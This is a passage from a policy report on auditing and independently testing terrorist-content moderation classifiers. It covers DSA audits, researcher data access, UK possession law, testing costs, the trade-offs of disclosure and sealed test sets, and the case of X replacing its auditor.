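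The auditors' methods come from financial auditing. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It describes auditors inspecting records, watching procedures, interviewing staff, seeking confirmation from third parties and repeating some steps themselves, all at one point in time. An accounting control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a classifier can drift between yearly audits.

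Auditors do criticise their clients. KPMG, one of the auditing firms, compared the 2024/25 audits and found that duties on content moderation drew the most negative opinions, especially the duties on complaints, priority reporters and misuse. These duties concern procedures, so a platform could fulfil them all with an inaccurate classifier.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors run automated accounts that behave like users and record how the platform responds. Earlier research of this kind found that TikTok gave users false explanations for its recommendations. It gave accounts that had never commented on anything the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of videos. A check of TikTok's documents would probably not have found this.

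Testers could adapt the method to terrorism rules by posting lawful news clips, sermons and documentaries and counting removals. That would give a false positive rate for the harmless material most at risk of wrongful removal, although the platform might treat new accounts more harshly than established ones. The test could not measure recall, because the testers would have to publish propaganda.

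### What researchers have obtained

Article 40 of the Act lets vetted researchers apply for non-public platform data to study risks such as the spread of illegal content. No published study appears to have used it to obtain data on terrorist content removals. Article 40(12) separately covers access to public data. The auditors, EY for Facebook and KPMG for TikTok, both left it out of their conclusions because of Commission investigations, so the first audits did not establish whether those platforms were giving researchers the access it requires.

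Researchers have meanwhile used what companies publish. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) compared Instagram's transparency reports with its entries in the EU's database of moderation decisions, its risk assessment and its audit. The study treats a mismatch, such as one between the account suspensions in a report and those in the database, as a possible sign of misreporting. This method can expose bad record-keeping but not wrong removals, because a company that deletes a news clip and logs the deletion correctly will have consistent records.

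From April 2024 to July 2025, the campaign group HateAid (2025) tried the complaint system by reporting illegal content to very large platforms and pursuing complaints and out-of-court settlements. It found serious deficiencies. Its cases were not a random sample, and they tested how platforms respond to reports, not how well classifiers find content.

Britain is further behind. Ofcom's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated services* (2025) described growing barriers, including the loss of data tools and the legal risk of collecting posts automatically. It gave the government three options: clarify the existing law, require services to provide data, or create an independent intermediary. Clarifying the law would do little for research on errors, because researchers would still have only public and donated data, and wrongly removed posts are no longer public. An intermediary could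 let approved researchers read removed posts in a secure environment, but Ofcom warned that it would be costly and that no existing body may have the skills to run it.

### Possessing the material

British law makes it risky, but not impossible, to hold a collection of terrorist material. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an attack, or to view it online, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and since 2019 the section has named academic research and journalism as examples. The offence would cover an attack manual but usually not a song praising Daesh. The Terrorism Act 2006 separately punishes people who distribute terrorist publications, either intending to encourage terrorism or being reckless about doing so.

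A university team has a clearer legal defence than a commercial laboratory or a campaign group, which would have to persuade a court that its excuse was reasonable. The police could still question academics, and a university may refuse to store the files.

Even companies with government backing struggle to get realistic data. In the second funding round, C4FF obtained data from the Internet Watch Foundation only by becoming a member, and Vistalworks could not get police data to check its results. PUBLIC found that officials and companies had misunderstood each other about how much data and testing the government would provide. Peersman called for an agreed international standard for test datasets, shared by child protection organisations, companies and researchers. No such standard appears to exist for terrorist content.

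### What a test would cost

Cost is a poor reason not to measure a tool's precision, though it is a good reason not to measure recall. If three experts each spent five minutes on each of 1,000 randomly chosen removals, the work would take 250 hours and cost £15,000 at an assumed £60 an hour. It would give the tool's precision to within about three percentage points. By comparison, each company in the first Safety Tech round received £85,000.

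Where terrorist content is very rare, measuring recall would require labelling 8.7 million random uploads. At 30 seconds each, this would take 72,500 hours and cost about £4.35 million. Concentrating on suspicious uploads would cost far less, but it requires the service's cooperation. The experts would also have to watch many violent videos, so the budget should include their care.

### The argument for secrecy

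The usual argument for withholding details is that people would use them to evade detection. Germany's regulators give this reason for keeping KIVI's keyword lists secret, and it would also explain why the developer described the Home Office tool's signals only in outline. Peersman and colleagues said a key challenge is to report an evaluation without helping attackers or harming commercial interests.

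The strength of the argument depends on what is published.

| Information | Use to an evader | Use to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Overall recall and false positive rate, with sample sizes | Almost none | Shows how precise the tool would be at a given base rate |
| False positive rate by language and type of content | Little | Shows whose lawful posts the tool flags |
| Recall for each kind of alteration | High, because it shows which edits work | Shows the worst case |
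| Test files, model or hash list | High, because an evader can try out files in private | Lets others repeat the test |

The Home Office published both overall rates in 2018, so it evidently did not think publishing them was dangerous. Its reasons for secrecy also would not apply to the missing error rates for news, prayer and war footage, since knowing that a tool wrongly flags sermons does not help anyone hide a propaganda video.

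The Internet Society objects that secrecy is a weak defence because detection by hash depends on keeping a growing number of databases secret, and even a small leak would let criminals flood the system with false matches. This is a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but it is also a reason to keep the lists out of public view.

A sealed test set avoids much of the difficulty. An accredited laboratory could hold the files, run each tool on them and publish the error rates, without showing the files to the developer or the model to the public. The GermEval organisers did a version of this by keeping their test labels secret. The laboratory would have to limit how often a developer submits new versions, because repeated scores gradually reveal what is in the set. It would also have to replace old files as propaganda changes.

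Publishing results without describing the method would leave readers with the same doubts as the Home Office's 94% figure. The laboratory could disclose the number, dates and sources of the files without releasing the files themselves.

### Where independence changed the result

X is the clearest case. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) compares its first two audits. In the first, FTI Consulting gave negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced risks, although the Commission was already investigating the same duties. It was the only one of 19 first-round audits to do so. X declined to act on the recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, which withheld its conclusions on duties under investigation, in line with guidance from an industry group it belongs to.

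X paid both firms, so payment alone does not explain the difference. The outcome changed because X was free to replace a critical auditor with one that would predictably stay silent. The audit report published by X (2025) also makes X responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing the benchmarks for its own audit. This does not show that FTI was right about X, and it does not concern the accuracy of a terrorism classifier.

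Other cases are smaller. Under questioning from journalists, the Home Office and its contractor admitted an arithmetical mistake, but the measured rates did not change. PUBLIC's ratings of how close the second-round tools were to practical use sometimes differed from the companies' own. A model scored lower on the EU-funded collection of radical posts when it was tested against a second set of labels, although the software and the posts were the same.

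Outsiders ran every test in the HateDay study, so the collapse in scores came from the change in data, not from who did the testing. A developer who used a random sample and published everything would have found the same collapse.

The benefit of independent testing is still only presumed for terrorist content classifiers. Ofcom's draft standard rewards outside verification as a precaution, but the developer chooses the verifier, as X did when it chose BDO.
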